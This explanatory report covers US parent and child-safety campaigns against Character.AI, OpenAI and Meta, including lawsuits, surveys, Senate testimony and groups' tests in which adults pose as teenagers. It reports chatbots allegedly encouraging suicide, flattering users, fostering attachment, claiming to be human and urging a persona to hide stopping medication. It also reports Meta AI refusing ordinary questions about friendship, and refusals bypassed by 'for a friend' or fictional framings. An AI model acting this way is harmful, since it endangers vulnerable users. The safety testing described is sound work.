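# Parent and child-safety pressure campaigns against chatbot companies

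## The deaths, the campaigners and the companies

Since late 2024, bereaved parents and child-safety groups in the United States have campaigned to make AI companies protect minors from their chatbots. Their main targets are Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Meta, which puts chatbots inside Instagram, WhatsApp and its other apps. The campaign grew out of the suicides of several teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Their parents hold the chatbots partly responsible, a claim OpenAI contests in court. Character.AI and Google, its business partner, settled the best-known suits against them in January 2026 on undisclosed terms.

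All three companies have changed what they offer teenagers since the campaign began, through age limits, parental controls and restricted teen versions. "Concession" here means a change of this kind made while a company is under pressure, whether or not the pressure caused it.

### Companion chatbots and general-purpose chatbots

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation, usually in writing. Its replies come from a large language model, which is software that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. A companion chatbot plays a character or keeps up a personal relationship with the user. On Character.AI, a user creates a character by writing a description, an opening greeting and sample dialogue to show how it speaks, then publishes it for others to talk to. Many of the characters come from films, games and books. Conversations with them are open-ended, with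 no task to finish and so no obvious point at which to stop. Character.AI withdrew open-ended chat from under-18s in November 2025.

Most people use a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Meta AI, to get an answer or a draft, but some also treat it as a confidant. The line between general-purpose and companion chatbots therefore depends on how people use them as well as on the product, and researchers draw it in different places. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey report on AI companions, counted ChatGPT and Claude as companions whenever teenagers used them that way, regardless of what their makers had intended.

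The two best-known deaths involved different kinds of chatbot, one a companion and the other a general assistant. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had spent months talking to a Character.AI character based on a television series. Adam Raine, who was 16, started using ChatGPT for help with homework, according to *How the AI Industry's Race To Dominance Has Harmed Children* (2026), a tracker by Revolving Door Project, a group that favours tighter regulation. A rule limited to products marketed as companions would cover Setzer's case but probably not Raine's. Meta offers both a general assistant and a set of AI characters.

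### How many teenagers use them

Most American teenagers use chatbots. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, which ran from 25 September to 9 October 2025. In it, 64% said they used chatbots, including about three in ten who did so daily. ChatGPT was the most widely used at 59%, while Meta AI was at 20% and Character.AI at 9%. The country has more than 20 million people of that age, so Character.AI's share amounts to nearly two million teenagers. Its use was about twice as common in households earning under $75,000 a year (14%) as in richer ones (7%). The survey predates Character.AI's withdrawal of open-ended chat.

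In the same survey, reported in *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), 57% of teenagers had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun. Far fewer had used them for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). These uses can overlap. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR (*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026) that he has chatbots write him practice questions, and that before a chemistry test he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be all right.

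Campaigners more often cite a much larger number from Common Sense Media, which surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. These figures are hard to reconcile with Pew's 12% or Character.AI's 9%. Much of the gap is probably due to differences in the questions, because Common Sense Media defined companions broadly and counted anyone who had tried one once. Michael Robb, a researcher at the organisation, told Education Week (2025) that the result was so high that he wondered whether some respondents had confused companions with chatbots like ChatGPT, though he still thought the true number was large.

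Newer surveys still disagree about how many young people turn to chatbots for emotional support. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) is based on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Two-thirds had used a chatbot. Of those who used any kind of AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly a third of the whole sample. The JED Foundation, a mental-health charity, surveyed 5,500 students of the same ages and got a higher figure. NPR reports that nearly two-thirds of them used chatbots both for schoolwork and for companionship or in moments of stress or loneliness. Most young people clearly use chatbots for some purpose, but estimates of the share who lean on them emotionally range from about one in eight to nearly two in three, depending on who is asked and how.

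Many children use chatbots before they reach the minimum age, which is 13 on the most popular services. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), based on a Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, reports use by 36% of 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds. Among teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly.

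None of this measures harm. The JED Foundation found that students who turned to AI when in distress were more likely to report poor mental health and past suicidal thoughts, but its head of research cautioned that the distress may have come first. Averages also don't describe the children the campaign is about. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, only 5% of children would take a personal problem to a chatbot before a person, but 14% of those who often felt lonely would.

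### The people and the organisations

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. That October she sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had drawn him into an intense attachment and encouraged him to take his life. Matthew and Maria Raine's son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025. In August they sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies liability and attributes the harm to Adam's misuse of the product.

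They joined an existing movement. The Star's *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety*, a New York Times report from March 2026, describes a video call on which Garcia told her story to other bereaved parents, most of whom blamed social media for their children's deaths. One of them, Julianna Arnold, founded the group Parents Rise with nine other families in early 2025. "Same problems, just called a different technology," she said of AI. The earlier campaigners had contacts in Congress and years of practice at hearings, but they had repeatedly lost, as dozens of federal bills on social media failed.

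Two legal organisations appear repeatedly in the lawsuits. The Social Media Victims Law Center is a law firm that was suing social-media companies before it began suing chatbot companies. Tech Justice Law, formerly the Tech Justice Law Project, is a nonprofit that brings cases with private firms as co-counsel, including Edelson in the Raines' case.

Among the advocacy groups, ParentsTogether organises parents nationally and has tested chatbots with adults posing as children. Heat Initiative, its partner in that work, first pressed Apple to act on child sexual abuse images. Fairplay opposes marketing to children and product designs that keep them online. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an older group, campaigns against pornography and sexual exploitation.

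Common Sense Media is a ratings organisation that tests or reviews products for children and publishes a verdict. Parents know it mainly for its film and app reviews. It rates Character.AI "Unacceptable" for under-18s, as Robb notes in a presentation on companions. Unlike Pew, which takes no policy positions, it also lobbies for legislation, so its surveys come from a participant in the dispute.

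Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021, and its main business was companion chat. In 2024 Google hired one of the founders, who was the chief executive, and licensed the company's technology. By contrast, teenagers are one of many groups of users for OpenAI and Meta, which also compete to build the most capable AI models.

### The tools of pressure

The lawsuits rest largely on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by a defective design or a missing warning. Families have filed most of them in California's state courts. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that on 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 such cases, including the Raines', to be coordinated. Coordination puts the cases before one court for the pretrial stages, so the parties argue shared questions of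 evidence and law only once.

State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can sue under consumer-protection and privacy law without having to show that a chatbot caused a particular death. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe eight suits that attorneys general filed separately on 14 October 2026, with shared lawyers and long identical passages. The suits mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. Many of the claims follow those that states brought against Meta over social media and settled in August 2026.

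Outside the courts, the groups publish product tests in which researchers pose as teenagers and record the chatbots' replies. They also draft and promote bills and, in California, ballot measures. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified together before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, and other parents have lobbied in state capitals.

Most of the campaigners' demands depend on knowing who is a minor. Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age, from checking an identity document to making an estimate. One form is age prediction, in which software estimates from behaviour whether an account belongs to a minor. Parental controls let a parent link to a teenager's account, limit it or receive alerts from it, but they help only if the parent knows the account exists. Some parents may not. In Pew's survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, while only about half of parents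 said their teenager did.

Much of the lawmaking happens in the states, so the campaign is under constant threat from preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In December 2025, when some in Congress were trying to block state regulation of AI, parents travelled to Washington and projected a protest message onto the National Gallery of Art. Polling gives the parents some leverage. Revolving Door Project cites a September 2025 survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, in which 90% of voters wanted Congress to put safeguards for children ahead of the AI industry's growth. Voters are likely to give that answer when a question sets children against an industry, but few politicians would want to campaign for the opposite position.

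### Timeline, October 2024 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over the death of her son. |
| August 2025 | Reuters reveals an internal Meta policy that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children; Meta then removes the passage. |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI over the death of their son. |
| September 2025 | Garcia and Matthew Raine testify before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. |
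| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. |
| October 2025 | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. |
| November 2025 | The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project file seven suits against OpenAI. |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle with Garcia and other families. |
| January 2026 | Meta pauses teenagers' access to its AI characters. |
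| 12 October 2026 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy, naming possible liability from lawsuits among the reasons. |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight state attorneys general sue OpenAI, four months after Florida did. |
| 1 December 2026 | The coordinated suits against OpenAI in San Francisco number 33. |

The last figure comes from Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The family's 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, died in April 2026, and their joining the lawsuit shows that the litigation now reaches beyond the United States.

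### Catastrophic risk and the question of transfer

Some people who worry about AI are concerned instead with catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass death or damage on that scale through misuse or loss of human control. For example, a model could give a small group the expertise to make and release a deadly engineered virus. A frontier-safety commitment is a company's promise or legal duty to test, secure, delay or halt its most capable models because of that risk. OpenAI made one in its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, promising to test its models for dangerous abilities and to hold back any that scored above a set level of risk until safeguards lowered the score.

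Transfer is the effect, if any, of child-safety pressure on such commitments. One reason to expect some is that OpenAI and Meta face both sets of demands, often from the same legislators. Another is that a court that holds a chatbot's maker liable for one kind of harm may find it easier to do so for another. Bernard and Hendrix note that the October 2026 state suits already cite the danger of "rogue" AI agents alongside the harm to children, and that Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

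There are equally concrete reasons to doubt that pressure over child safety will carry over to catastrophic AI risks. Parents can tell a senator what happened to their child, but nobody can yet testify about an AI catastrophe. The remedies also differ. An age check doesn't stop an adult from seeking help with a weapon, and Character.AI, which conceded the most under pressure, was never among the companies whose models raise the most serious concerns. The campaigns could even set back efforts to reduce catastrophic risks if a legislature or company treated protections for teenagers as a substitute for more demanding duties on the most capable models.

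## The parents' case that chatbots are defective products

Families have sued the makers of films, video games and role-playing books over deaths that followed their use, but American judges have generally refused to treat the ideas in such works as defective products. Parents suing chatbot companies try to avoid that result by arguing that the way the companies designed their chatbots led to the dangerous conversations and caused the harm.

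### The argument from design

In the motion published with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers for the plaintiffs in seven suits against OpenAI object that ChatGPT stored intimate details in a lasting memory, imitated human empathy, flattered users, echoed their emotions, pushed to keep conversations going and was available at any hour. Megan Garcia made similar complaints about Character.AI, saying its characters stuttered, showed the dots that mean someone is typing and often insisted, when asked, that they were real people.

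Together, these features could make a teenager's low mood worse. The chatbot's memory and human manner make it seem to know him and care about him. It tends to agree with him, so it may agree that his life is hopeless. He can also talk to it at any time, which gives him less reason to talk to anyone who might notice and step in. The parents add that the companies left out the last safeguard, a way to alert an adult. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told senators that Character.AI had no way to do this when her son wrote about suicide.

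On the parents' account, a chatbot differs from a novel about suicide because it composes its replies for one child, over months, from what he has told it. "Misuse" is also a weak defence, because under product law a manufacturer is expected to plan for misuse it can foresee, and a company that offers a sympathetic chatbot can foresee that unhappy teenagers will confide in it. The adults around a child may know much less than the company about his chatbot use. Sewell Setzer's mother says in her complaint that his therapist did not know he used Character.AI and attributed his troubles to social media.

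The same features are also useful. A chatbot tutor works better if it remembers which problems a pupil got wrong, and many people like a friendly tone. So it is not enough for the parents to show that the design carried a risk.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

The suits combine several legal claims, and each is difficult for the parents in a different place.

A design-defect claim usually comes under strict liability, so the plaintiff doesn't have to show that the company was careless. California's Supreme Court adopted strict liability in 1963. As SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts, the court reasoned that manufacturers should bear the cost of injuries from defective products because injured people have no power to protect themselves. A plaintiff must show that the thing is a product, that its design was defective and that the defect was a substantial factor in the harm.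 California courts have two tests for a design defect. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The second weighs the design's risks against its benefits, taking account of safer designs the maker could have used. Once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the harm, the second test requires the maker to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

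Plaintiffs may struggle to compare a language model with a safer design. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why their systems choose one word over another. If nobody can trace a reply to a piece of programming, it is hard to show which change would have prevented it. Plaintiffs can avoid much of this difficulty by challenging the parts that engineers build around the model, such as the memory, the age check and the rule for responding when software detects a user in crisis.

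To win a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must show that the company knew or should have known of a danger that ordinary users would not recognise, that it gave no adequate warning, and that a warning would have prevented the harm. Under Florida law, which governed Garcia's case, the claim fails if the plaintiff ignored a warning label or already knew the risk.

Negligence depends on the company's conduct, so a claim can succeed even if a court decides that a chatbot is a service rather than a product. The plaintiff must prove that the company owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the harm. Duty is often the obstacle in suicide cases, because the law doesn't normally require anyone to prevent another person's self-harm unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Plaintiffs can sometimes rely on a criminal statute to show a breach. Four of the eight suits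 in the San Francisco motion cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

A wrongful-death claim lets close relatives recover for their own losses, such as the support the dead person would have given them. They must prove one of the other wrongs and show that it caused the death. California courts have usually treated suicide as a separate act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the death, unless the carelessness brought on an uncontrollable impulse. They are less strict when a defendant meant to cause serious distress, so plaintiffs have a reason to allege deliberate conduct.

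### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia, a lawyer, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. She alleged that Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and became addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew to his bedroom and quit his basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters, and he sent his last messages to that character.

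The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. A judge deciding such a request assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers only whether they would amount to a legal claim. On 21 May 2025, Conway let most of the case proceed on that basis, without making any finding about what had happened to Sewell. Garcia attached the order to her Senate testimony.

Character.AI relied heavily on the First Amendment, arguing that its users had a right to receive what its characters wrote. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025) reports that Garcia disagreed. She argued that the amendment protects speech but not text that software predicts, and that output this harmful would be unprotected in any case. Conway held that the company could invoke its users' rights, just as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law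 on behalf of young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment covers, without explaining what made them alike. Conway wanted to know whether the output expressed anything. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model.

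Garcia later told senators that the court had so far rejected the free-speech defence. That slightly overstates the ruling, because Conway had left the company free to raise it again once there was evidence.

The defendants also called Character.AI a service. According to National Law Review, Garcia had argued that the app was a product because it had a definite appearance and location on a phone and every user got the same copy. Conway treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app itself, but not so far as they arose from the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects she listed included the lack of age checks or a way to report problems, the chatbots' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of those alleged defects.

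Conway also found that the company owed a duty of care, although it had never had custody of Sewell. In Florida, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it owes such a duty. Google stayed in the case because Garcia had alleged that it supplied a component of the app, in the form of technology and specialised computing, and knew from its employees' research that the underlying model was dangerous. Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

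In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman criticized almost every part of the ruling. He argued that words strung together are speech by definition and that the only real question is who is speaking. He also called the distinction between an app's defects and its ideas illusory, because nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app tells people. He doubted the failure-to-warn claim, asking whether Garcia would have seen a warning in an app that her son used. He also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check, since the First Amendment bars the government from requiring one. A month later, the Supreme Court weakened that last argument, at least for sexual content, by upholding a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites.

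Goldman's objection to separating design from ideas is strongest for the human mannerisms, which exist largely in the characters' words. It is weaker for an age check or a reporting button, which can work the same way whatever the conversation is about. Conway's distinction may therefore hold for only some of the alleged defects.

No higher court has resolved the question. In July 2025, Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal of her order, and the January 2026 settlement ended the case. Other judges may find the order persuasive, but it doesn't bind them.

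### Raine v. OpenAI

The Raines apply the same theory to a general-purpose chatbot. According to their complaint, Adam was confiding suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT by November 2024, two months after he started using it. They allege that ChatGPT at first encouraged him to think positively but from January 2025 gave him information about methods. They say it repeatedly advised him to seek help but also discouraged him several times from telling his family. OpenAI's monitoring software had repeatedly flagged his messages for self-harm, and the Raines allege that the company did nothing about it.

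By October 2025 the Raines had amended their complaint to add a more serious accusation. They allege that OpenAI once had safety protocols that automatically ended a conversation when its software detected suicidal thoughts or planning, and that it removed them before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used. If the Raines can prove this, it would show that a different design was feasible, because OpenAI had already built one, and that the company understood the danger. It would also make the conduct look deliberate. They would still have to persuade a jury that the older design was safer, and experts could reasonably disagree about that, because ending a conversation can leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to.

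In November 2025, OpenAI argued in its defence that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and had sought information elsewhere, including from another AI service. It said that, by his own account, he had reached out to people he trusted and they had ignored him. It also said he had broken its terms of service, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and had got past the chatbot's warnings by pretending that his questions were about a fictional character. OpenAI counted more than 100 occasions on which ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people.

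The breach of terms is probably the weakest of these points, since a manufacturer can't usually escape strict liability by forbidding a use it expects. The referrals are harder to assess. They are good evidence that ChatGPT did not simply encourage Adam, and a jury might see them as reasonable care. But they also suggest that the system detected signs of danger more than 100 times and let the conversations continue, which is close to the defect the Raines allege.

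### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

The coordinated suits against OpenAI are formally called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. Judge Stephen Murphy's order of 3 February 2026 covers 12 suits from four California counties. Early reports of the hearing counted 13, apparently because they included one that Murphy left out for lack of proper notice.

OpenAI supported coordinating the cases. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing over the death of an elderly woman. Raine and the bank, both represented by the law firm Edelson, may have had the most to lose from delay. Murphy's order paused every case until a new judge took over, and during the pause nobody could file motions over evidence or challenge the legal basis of a complaint. The order made OpenAI's earlier request for a stay unnecessary.

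Judge Ethan Schulman, who now has the cases, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August 2026, with four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he threatened to restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate, and that Microsoft is also a defendant.

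Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits in October and expected them to join the proceeding. Bernard and Hendrix counted four from the group and its partners that week, on top of a dozen earlier ones. By 1 December the total was 33, nearly three times the number in February. So far the judges have ruled only on how to organise the cases. According to Focal News, a central question is still whether ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI maintains that it is a service. The court does not appear to have ruled on that question or set a trial date.

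Parents of teenagers are the campaign's most visible members, but many of these plaintiffs are adults or the families of adults. Of the eight suits in the original motion, five concerned deaths, at the ages of 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Survivors filed the other three. Two of the October plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT brought on a psychosis from which they are now recovering. A finding that the design is defective would therefore cover harm to adults as well as children, and OpenAI could not necessarily fix the defect by barring children.

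A related dispute involves Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both families' lawyers allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including a belief that she was spying on him. First County Bank, her executor, sued in state court, and a representative of Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal suit because the state suit covered the same events, but he refused on 13 April 2026. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused a killing and whether it caused a suicide are not necessarily the same question. The ruling lets the suit continue but doesn't address whether ChatGPT was defective or caused either death.

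### The Senate hearing of 16 September 2025

The parents had asked Congress to act before any of these cases could reach a jury. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called a hearing of the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified, along with an anonymous mother who said her son had harmed himself after using Character.AI and was now in an institution. Raine told the senators that his family had thought ChatGPT was a study tool. Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots* reports that experts from Common Sense Media and the American Psychological Association asked for age verification, mandatory safety testing and company liability.

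Garcia made six requests of Congress. She asked it to ban "romantic or sensual" chatbot output for children, to require age assurance, safety testing and crisis protocols, and to continue investigating the industry. Her other three requests reflected obstacles in her own case. She asked Congress to protect state product-liability and consumer law, on which her suit depended. She wanted a guarantee that parents could see their children's data, because Character.AI had claimed Sewell's final messages as trade secrets and she had not been allowed to read them. She also asked Congress to make clear that the First Amendment is no defence for exploiting children, which it could do only in part, since the courts decide what the Constitution protects.

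Hawley pointed out that Meta and the other companies he had invited had sent no executives. Character.AI offered its sympathies in a statement and said it had already given senators information. Hawley promised to keep pressing for a law that would let victims sue. A federal statute could spare families the argument over whether a chatbot is a product or a service, but they would still have to prove what caused each death.

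### Proving what caused a death

A family can win if a jury finds it more likely than not that a defect in the chatbot was a substantial factor in the harm, even if illness, loneliness or trouble at school also contributed. Earlier suicidal thoughts do not rule out liability either, because a company may have to take care with users who are already at risk. The Raines could therefore win even if much of what OpenAI says about Adam's history is true.

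Chat records give these cases unusually detailed evidence of what a teenager wrote, when he wrote it and how the chatbot replied. But they can't establish what he would have done without the chatbot, and the order of events often fits more than one explanation. Sewell was diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder after he had started using Character.AI. The app may have made him ill, or he may have turned to it more as an illness developed, or both. Conway did not have to decide between these explanations, and no jury will decide because the case settled.

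Mathias Habib's case could leave fewer rival explanations. Tech Justice Law, which represents his family, says that he had no history of mental-health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. OpenAI will be able to contest this account. Even if it is accurate, the absence of a known cause is only indirect evidence that ChatGPT was responsible, because families and police can miss signs of distress.

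Individual cases are also a poor guide to how often chatbots cause harm. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or 1.2 million people, wrote about suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week. In a group that large, some people would die by suicide whatever the chatbot wrote, and the chatbot may have helped others who have no reason to sue. Only research on users as a whole could separate these effects.

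A trial might establish more about the companies than about the deaths. Before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The families could learn whether OpenAI removed a safeguard, what its staff knew about the risk and which alternatives they had considered. Those facts matter to every user, and they are easier to prove than the reasons for a suicide. A settlement ends the case without a finding and can keep those facts from the public. But OpenAI would have to settle with a large and growing number of plaintiffs to be sure of avoiding a trial.

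## The child-safety groups' case for testing first

A family can sue over a chatbot only after someone has been harmed, and a verdict may take years. Child-safety groups therefore argue that a product children use should pass an independent safety test before release, and that companion chatbots should stay closed to minors until they pass one. Several groups have also run their own tests on chatbots that teenagers could already use.

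### What the groups want

Robbie Torney, who leads AI testing at Common Sense Media, made the case at the Senate hearing where Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified. Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, said that nobody would let a company sell children untested toys or medicines. He wanted Congress to require tests for chatbots too, with public reports of any failures. He also wanted companies to keep under-18s away from companion features, which he defined to include any chat about mental health or emotional support. That would restrict ChatGPT as well as Character.AI.

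Parents can't easily test the chatbots themselves. Torney told the senators that safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, because the growing text crowds the safety instructions out of the model's working memory. A parent who tries an app for ten minutes may therefore see only how it behaves before its safeguards weaken. The company can run longer tests, but it profits when teenagers keep talking, so the groups want an outsider to judge the results.

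The groups disagree about how much to restrict. ParentsTogether and Heat Initiative want Character.AI limited to verified adults. Common Sense Media opposes AI companions for anyone under 18 but accepts some other uses of chatbots. In *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025), it advised no chatbots up to age 5, supervised use from 6 to 12, and independent use from 13 to 17 only for schoolwork and creative projects. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against online hate and disinformation, puts more weight on safer design and on risk assessments that outside experts can audit, though it also wants OpenAI to enforce its age limits.

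Fairplay also objects to the chatbots' design. In July 2026 Meta announced that it would alert supervising parents if a teenager discussed suicide or self-harm with Meta AI. Fairplay replied in its *Statement on Meta AI Teen Self-Harm Alerts to Supervising Parents* (2026) that Meta should stop building chatbots that keep teenagers engaged through compulsive use and emotional attachment.

It is also unclear whether the proposed ban on companions would ever end. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) recommends no companions under 18, without conditions. But Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory helped with the tests, said in the same announcement that children should stay away "until there are stronger safeguards". Torney argues both that companions give dangerous advice and that teenagers shouldn't become attached to software that praises them without limit. A companion that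 gave better advice could pass a safety test and open to teenagers, but a test can't settle the objection to attachment.

### Posing as a child

For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), ParentsTogether Action worked with Heat Initiative to test Character.AI, with adult researchers posing as five invented children aged 12 to 15. For each child, the researchers chose ten suitable characters that had at least 5,000 earlier interactions. They first talked to each character for 15 minutes, giving the child's age within the first five. They then dropped 24 of the 50 characters for contributing too little of their own and held longer conversations with the other 26. The researchers raised some of the sensitive subjects, and the characters raised others.

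In about 50 hours the researchers logged 669 harmful interactions, or roughly one every five minutes. They counted each reply that contained harmful content as one interaction, however many sentences it had. A paediatrician, Jenny Radesky, helped them sort the replies into categories:

| Category | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
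| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental-health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

These categories are broad. "Grooming" covers simulated sexual acts between an adult character and a child, but also flirting, cuddling and excessive praise. A character could add to the racism count by failing to challenge a stereotype the researcher had introduced. The total is therefore a poor measure of how serious a typical reply was. Some replies were still alarming. One character urged a 13-year-old persona to stop taking prescribed antidepressants and helped her plan to hide this from her parents. Character.AI's filters did sometimes work. When the same persona tried to describe harming herself, the service blocked the message and offered a helpline.

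The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ChatGPT for *Fake Friend* (2025), first published that August. Its researchers registered accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, one depressed, one fixated on losing weight and one curious about drink and drugs. They sent 20 prepared prompts for each, and when ChatGPT refused, they could often get an answer by claiming that the question was for a friend or a presentation. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) recounts that Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of these exchanges and found that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then supplied detailed plans.

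The better-known figure, 53%, comes from the second part. CCDH sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the API, the interface that programmers use, and judged 638 of the 1,200 responses harmful. A second researcher checked these judgments, and a third helped resolve disagreements. But the prompts did not come from accounts registered to children, so the 53% describes the model more than ChatGPT's treatment of a known 13-year-old. CCDH found that the API was, if anything, safer than ChatGPT, with at least one harmful response to only 36 of the 60 prompts.

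CCDH sent each prompt 20 times, so the model gave harmful answers to those 36 prompts in 638 of 720 attempts, or 89%, and never to the other 24. This consistency supports CCDH's claim that the failures were not flukes, but it also means that the headline percentage depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose. The questions ranged from the best foods for stress to direct questions about suicide, and a different list could have produced 30% or 80%.

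CCDH later repeated the test with GPT-5, which OpenAI had presented as safer. According to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026), notes of a briefing for European child-safety organisations, the share of harmful responses rose from 43% to 53%. The original report gave 53% for the older model, and the notes don't explain why their starting figure is lower. Until that discrepancy is explained, the retest is weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse, though it suggests the problem persisted.

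### Common Sense Media's ratings

Common Sense Media turns similar tests into a one-word verdict for parents. Its testers pose as teenagers with different temperaments, often repeat a prompt because replies vary, and use accounts with teen protections switched on where they can. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets out the current criteria. Assessors judge a product against eight principles, such as safety, fairness, responsible use of data and support for human relationships. They also test for "Red Lines", harms that may be irreversible: help with suicide or self-harm, sexual exploitation, access to dangerous substances, disordered eating, and the reinforcement of delusions. The pass mark for detecting a clear disclosure that a child is in crisis is currently 95%.

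The overall rating runs from Minimal through Low, Moderate and High to Unacceptable. Assessors weigh how likely each harm is against how bad it would be, and they don't average the eight scores, so good homework help can't offset a failure in a suicidal crisis. A severe harm warrants at least a High rating even when it is unlikely, and an Unacceptable rating when it is merely infrequent. Assessors also judge a product more strictly if millions of children use it or if families can't turn it off. These rules make it hard for a popular general-purpose chatbot to score well. The ratings cover only present effects on children, not possible future harms, including catastrophic ones.

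| Published | Product | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Gemini, teen version | Low |
| 30 April 2025 | Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companions | Unacceptable |
| 28 August 2025 | Meta AI | Unacceptable |
| 5 September 2025 | Gemini, under-13 and teen versions | High |
| 27 January 2026 | Grok | Unacceptable |
| 15 July 2026 | AI answers in Google Search | Unacceptable |

The Meta AI assessment is among the most damaging. Torney told senators that Meta AI gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one in five conversations where testers' messages clearly contained self-harm or suicide content. He added that The Washington Post had reviewed the tests and that many of the results had been independently corroborated. Common Sense Media (2025) also found the filters misdirected, since Meta AI would discuss eating-disorder behaviour but refused to answer ordinary questions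 about friendship and growing up.

Gemini did better. It told children plainly that it was a computer and not a friend, but it missed signs of serious mental illness. A year earlier, Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024) had reported a Low rating for the teen version, with praise for its stricter content rules. The ratings alone don't show whether Google made the product worse or Common Sense Media began testing mental-health conversations more rigorously.

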